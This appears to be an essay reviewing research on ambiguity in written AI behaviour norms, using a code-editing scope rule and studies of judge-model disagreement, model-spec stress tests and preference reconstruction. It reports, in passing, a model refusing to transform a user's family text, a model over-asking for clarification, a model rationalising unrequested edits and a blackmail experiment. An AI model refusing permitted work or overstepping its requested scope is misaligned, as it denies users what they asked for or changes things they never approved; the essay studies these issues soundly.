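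Evidence from content moderation suggests that much of a standard's meaning is in its exceptions. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compares a definition of harassment that runs to more than 300 lines with a one-paragraph version derived from it. Models that read only the paragraph disagreed with each other much more often than models that read the whole document. Berlin and Swanda attribute the difference to the longer document's explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility aimed at the AI. An experienced moderator might make these exceptions anyway, but the models given the paragraph had only that text and their own assumptions. The explanation is plausible, although the study didn't test the exclusions separately from the rest of the document.

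### Terms with several meanings

"Requested" can refer to an edit or to a result, and "style" is at least as ambiguous. It could mean layout, naming, or habits such as how a program handles bad input. In the paging program, `get_page` returns an empty list when a caller asks for a page past the end. A new input check that raises an error could match the file's layout and naming but not the way it handles bad input.

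Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a way to measure such openness. They give raters a rule and a set of cases, and ask whether the rule permits each case and whether it prohibits it. They combine the two answers into one judgment between 0 and 1. If *x* is the average judgment across raters, the disagreement about a case is:

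> d = 4x(1 − x)

For each case, *d* is 0 when all the raters give the same definite answer, and 1 when they split evenly or are all unsure. The rule's ambiguity is the average of *d* over the cases.

Suppose ten programmers apply "make only the changes requested" to the three patches. All ten allow patch A, one allows patch B and five allow patch C. The disagreement scores are 0, 0.36 and 1, so the ambiguity is about 0.45. The sentence "change only the last line of `get_page`, and add nothing" would score 0, because everyone would allow A and reject the other two. But it would forbid patch C even for people who want every page to be complete. A developer who tried only to reduce ambiguity could therefore end up with a clear rule that few users want.

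Dong and colleagues also tested rules that sound decisive but divide people in practice. A language model asked to rate the ambiguity of the text alone failed to identify these rules. Simulated raters who applied the rules to cases did much better. In one domain, university speech policies, the simulated scores also correlated substantially with scores from real people. "Make only the changes requested" sounds decisive too, so reading it is probably a poor way to find out how much it leaves open.

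In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One dissenter is a low bar for disagreement, but one of the five most divisive rules was to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue". This resembles a scope norm because it limits a model to what the user has provided.

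He and colleagues then told the judges how to interpret the rules, for example by following the literal text or the rule's purpose. Most of these instructions reduced disagreement about the rule on assumptions. For editing, a developer could add that "requested" refers to the result the user wants. That would help with patch C, though a judge would still have to work out what that result is.

### Weight against other aims

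Suppose the user asks the model to fix the missing item "and make sure paging is reliable". Input checks would make the function more reliable but the patch longer. A norm against unrequested changes doesn't specify how much extra reliability would justify another line. A rubric needs a number for this, so whoever sets the penalty for unrequested changes has to decide.

Stress tests of the Model Spec show that models can diverge when a document leaves such trade-offs open. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use. They drew pairs of values and had models write requests that set the two against each other, such as a request for a one-paragraph business case with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered. For each value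 in the pair, a grader scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour), and the researchers measured the spread of the scores. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

The researchers then had three judge models check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. All five models failed the check in 0.7% of the scenarios where they gave similar answers, and in 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. Varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so Zhang and colleagues interpret these joint failures as a sign of conflicts or ambiguities in the document. Some of the increase could instead come from hard requests, which can produce both varied answers and poor ones. But the researchers found real conflicts when they read examples, such as between assuming good intentions and avoiding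 harm.

The three judges also disagreed. Each pair gave the same verdict in 68% to 77% of cases, and chance-corrected agreement among all three was moderate (0.42). The case closest to editing was a request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. The model declined and suggested sharing the account as it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged this compliant because the Model Spec lets the model push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because the Model Spec also lets users have their own text transformed. Both passages were relevant, so the judges needed to know which one took priority.

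Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that how strictly judge models apply a rule also depends on how many other rules surround it. They shortened the Model Spec to 57 headings, including "Avoid overstepping" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Six judge models assessed 500 conversations under each rule alone and under the full list. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full list, and nearly all the changes were towards more lenient judgments. All six judges were less likely to find a breach of the rule against pursuing other objectives when it appeared in the full list.

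The researchers call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list of rules doesn't match its separate verdicts on each rule. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when the list had two rules, and 40% to 80% when it had all 57. For patch C, the lenient verdict could be the better one. A judge given only "Avoid overstepping" might reject the helper fix, while a judge also given "Respect the letter and spirit of instructions" might accept it. But the judge then sets the balance between the two rules, and the developer may not know what that balance is.

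A stated order of priority helps only some judges. When Liao and colleagues added OpenAI's authority levels to the list, three judges became more consistent, two became less consistent and one didn't change significantly. An automated procedure that rewrote the rules, using a single judge model, worked better. The two best rewrites, which added explicit priorities and exemptions, made verdicts consistent in 18% and 21% of new conversations where they had been inconsistent, and made them inconsistent in 4% where they had been consistent. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily right, and the study used only the headings of the Model Spec, whose full text has explanations and examples that may settle some of these conflicts.

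### Applying the sentence too widely

A model can also apply a scope norm to changes the norm was never meant to prevent. Suppose the user asks for a clearer name for the function `page_bounds` and mentions only its definition. `get_page` calls the function by its old name, so the program will crash unless the model updates that line too. A programmer would make this change without thinking, but a model with a strong habit of changing only what the user named might leave it out.

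Useful warnings could disappear in the same way. A note that the helper may also be faulty changes nothing in the code, so it can't break a rule about changes. But a model that has learned to associate "only what was requested" with brief answers might omit the note anyway. A compliance check wouldn't catch the omission, because patch A complies with or without a note. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in responses to a request for homemade weapons for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused and passed the compliance check, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself.

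The best evidence on editing comes from the study by Luo and colleagues, in which a model that shortened finished patches sometimes removed code that the fix depended on. The model was instructed to be concise, so the study is only a rough guide to the effects of a scope norm. Evidence about lost warnings is harder to find.

Judge models may contribute to the problem. Berlin and Swanda compared the verdicts of GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, with those of Claude Opus 4.6. In 93% of their disagreements, Nano flagged the conversation and Opus did not. Nano matched harmful keywords and failed to apply the exclusions that followed them. If a small judge treated a scope norm the same way, adding "except where the result needs other changes" might do little to protect patch C.

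He and colleagues found that all five of their judges generally leaned towards broad interpretations of rules. This could imply that judges won't apply scope norms too widely, because their broad interpretations follow a rule's purpose. The purpose of a scope norm is presumably to spare users changes they don't want, and by that standard a judge could well accept patch C. A judge that stretched the word "changes" to cover notes would be broad in a different and less helpful way.

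### Working back from choices to principles

Researchers can start from people's choices and look for rules that explain them, instead of writing a rule and seeing what it misses. Preference data records which of two responses someone preferred but usually not why. A method called *inverse constitutional AI* tries to recover the reasons. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir et al., 2026) describes how the method works and where it falls short.

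One method shows a language model pairs of responses with the preferred one marked, and the model proposes principles that could explain the choices. The method groups similar principles, and a model applies each one to each pair, either voting for one response or marking the principle as not applicable. The method then selects a short list of principles. To test the list, another model uses it to predict which response people preferred in pairs not used in the selection. The share of correct predictions measures how well the written principles reproduce the original choices.

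For editing, the data would be pairs of working patches and programmers' choices between them. Suppose the method proposed these principles:

- prefer the patch that changes fewer lines
- prefer the patch that stays inside the function the user named
- prefer the patch that gives the right result for every page.

The principles about lines and functions favour patch A over patch C, and the one about results favours C. A simple majority vote therefore picks A, but a model that gives correct results more weight picks C from the same list.

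Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters with three collections of choices between chat answers. The lists reproduced 64.5% of the held-out choices when a model applied the principles and 60.7% with a majority vote, compared with 50% for guessing. The two procedures picked the same response only 73% of the time.

Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied to a pair of responses, they favoured the same response about 72% of the time. A single model judging the same pairs twice gave matching votes about 81% of the time. So part of the disagreement between models is random variation, but part comes from differences in interpretation.

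No list could predict every choice, because people choose inconsistently and have different tastes. The principles also came from a language model, and a careful human writer might do better. The other 35.5% of choices therefore don't show that people relied on something words can't express. But 64.5% may overstate the list's contribution, because the model applying it can also use its own preferences. A model that already tends to reject needless renaming would choose patch A over patch B regardless of the list. The disagreement between the two ways of applying the list is clearer evidence that something is lost, since both used the same principles.

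Better principles help somewhat. In a revised version of the method, a model discards weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones after seeing cases where they fail. Agreement between the model and the majority vote rose from 73% to 78%, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the model (64.6% versus 65.5%). The written principles therefore captured more of the model's decisions, though they predicted barely more of people's choices.

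### What 300 lines can settle

Berlin and Swanda tried to put nearly all of the labeling decision into words. Their document for each category of harmful content includes required elements, decision logic, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. To find gaps, they have models from different companies label the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects.

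They tested the documents on conversations that they hadn't used to write them. The table shows how often each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether someone in a conversation intended harassment, per 1,000 conversations:

| Model | With the paragraph | With the full document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

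The 57-fold reduction for GPT-5.4 Mini is the largest in the study. It is impressive, but harassment is rare in ordinary conversations and the exclusions narrow the category further, so the answer is nearly always no and judges agree easily. Whether a patch stays within scope is likely to be unclear much more often.

The detail was also hard for people to use. On a set of harmful requests, three human annotators with the full document disagreed about nonviolent crime in 301 cases per 1,000, while three leading models disagreed in 84. The annotators sometimes relied on their own sense of harm instead of the written rules. A document like this could therefore work for a judge model during training, but few users would read one before asking a model to fix a bug.

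An equivalent document for code editing might contain rulings such as these:

- If the reported fault also occurs in a function that the named function calls, fix it there too, unless other callers already compensate for it.
- When renaming something, update every reference to it.
- Correct any comment that the fix has made false.
- Mention faults with a different cause, but leave them alone.

With the code available to check for other callers, these rulings would settle most of the argument over patch C, but they would be wrong for some teams. A company that freezes shared code before a release would want the model to mention the helper but leave it unchanged. More lines could cover that case, but the model would still need to know that a freeze was in force.

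Even the long documents didn't fully settle how much weight to give competing considerations. The leading models still disagreed 191 times across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found most of the cases ambiguous, with each model citing a different passage of the same document. They had tried to settle such conflicts by stating how cautious to be in each category, but two models could read the same level, such as "HIGH" or "MODERATE", and still decide the same case differently. An instruction like "Keep changes fairly small" would probably have the same problem.

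Agreement between judges doesn't show that they agree with people, as *Agreement Without Alignment* found with rubrics. The models' labels were closer to people's labels when the models had the full document than when they had shorter definitions, but those people were working from the document too. Whoever writes the rulings on editing would need to check them against what users choose, perhaps with pairs of patches like those described above.

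### Rules, reasons and examples

There is no consensus on how to make up for what a short sentence leaves out. OpenAI argues for written defaults in its Model Spec, using the example of a request for code that doesn't say whether the user wants a detailed explanation or just something to run. A model could in theory infer this from general principles, but OpenAI says doing so each time is impractical and makes the model less predictable. With a default, users know what they will get unless they ask for something else. If the default for editing were a small patch, for example, they could rely on getting one and ask for a clean-up when they wanted it.

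OpenAI gives two reasons not to rely on capable models to infer what users want. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in fields like mathematics, where there is an objective standard of success, but it can't decide which trade-offs people should accept. A model also rarely knows the user's full situation. Both reasons apply to editing, but only up to a point. An agent can read the code to find out whether other functions compensate for the error in `page_bounds`, but not whether the owner would prefer a complete fix today or a smaller patch to review. A default is most useful for questions of preference like that one.

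In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI but was giving personal views, says that people can debate rules, decide on them, and then follow them even if they disagree. Programming teams already treat style this way, because whether names use underscores matters less than everyone doing the same thing. This is a good argument for writing down conventions that come up every day, but it helps less with a background standard that nobody has noticed yet, because people can't debate a rule before they know they need it.

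Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable and easier to test, and keeps some for especially high-stakes behaviour. For most other behaviour it prefers to explain its reasons, because models can apply rules badly in situations their writers didn't foresee. A scope norm with a reason might be "make only the changes requested, because someone has to review every line and other code may depend on what you change". This would discourage unrequested renaming in a shared file. The reason would also explain why it is right to update calls to a renamed function, and why the norm matters less in a private draft.

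Reasons give a model more room to make excuses, though. It could decide, for example, that reviewers will be grateful for the input checks. Anthropic's blackmail experiments support training on reasons, but the result may not carry over to editing.

The two companies' positions are closer than this contrast suggests. Barak wants models to use judgment in unforeseen situations, as long as they use it to interpret the rules and don't make up their own. OpenAI agrees that explicit rules can't capture everything that matters, and expects broader skills such as respecting scopes of autonomy to become more important as models act more independently. Barak also tried prompts on ChatGPT and Claude and found their responses more similar than different, which suggests some of the contrast is in what the companies publish rather than in how their models behave.

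Another option is to rely more on worked examples. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* recommends supplementing principles with human decisions about particular cases from varied contexts and cultures, so that a model can learn what the principles mean from how people applied them. OpenAI's Model Spec already pairs principles with examples. The company says these usually involve a hard prompt near a decision boundary, and that it includes only a small number and leaves out unnecessary complications.

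Mowshowitz objects that the answers to the easy examples in the October 2026 revision are *overdetermined*, meaning that several considerations all lead to the same answer. An editing example would have this fault if the user said "change only the last line, because we release tonight" and the model rejected patch B. The explicit instruction, the release and the general scope norm all count against B, so a reader can't tell whether the norm alone would have been enough.

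Neither easy examples nor broader tests help a model with patch C, where the considerations conflict. OpenAI could reply that an easy example still shows the right tone, and that its tests cover more situations than a readable document could. Its preference for simple examples is sensible, since a model might learn the wrong lesson from a confusing one.

A pair of examples that differ in one fact would be more informative. In both, the user reports that `get_page` loses items. In the first, no other function calls `page_bounds`, and the approved response is patch C. In the second, another function calls `page_bounds` and adds one to the result, and the approved response is patch A with a note about the helper. The pair would show that the right patch depends on the effect on other code, not on the number of lines. It would also show when an exception applies, which a single approved patch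 can't do.

Models can over-apply examples too, as when Gemini 3 Flash learned to ask for clarification about almost everything. It is also unclear how much examples add to rules that are already detailed. Berlin and Swanda didn't test which parts of their documents improved agreement, so the gains could have come from the worked examples, the exclusions or the decision logic.
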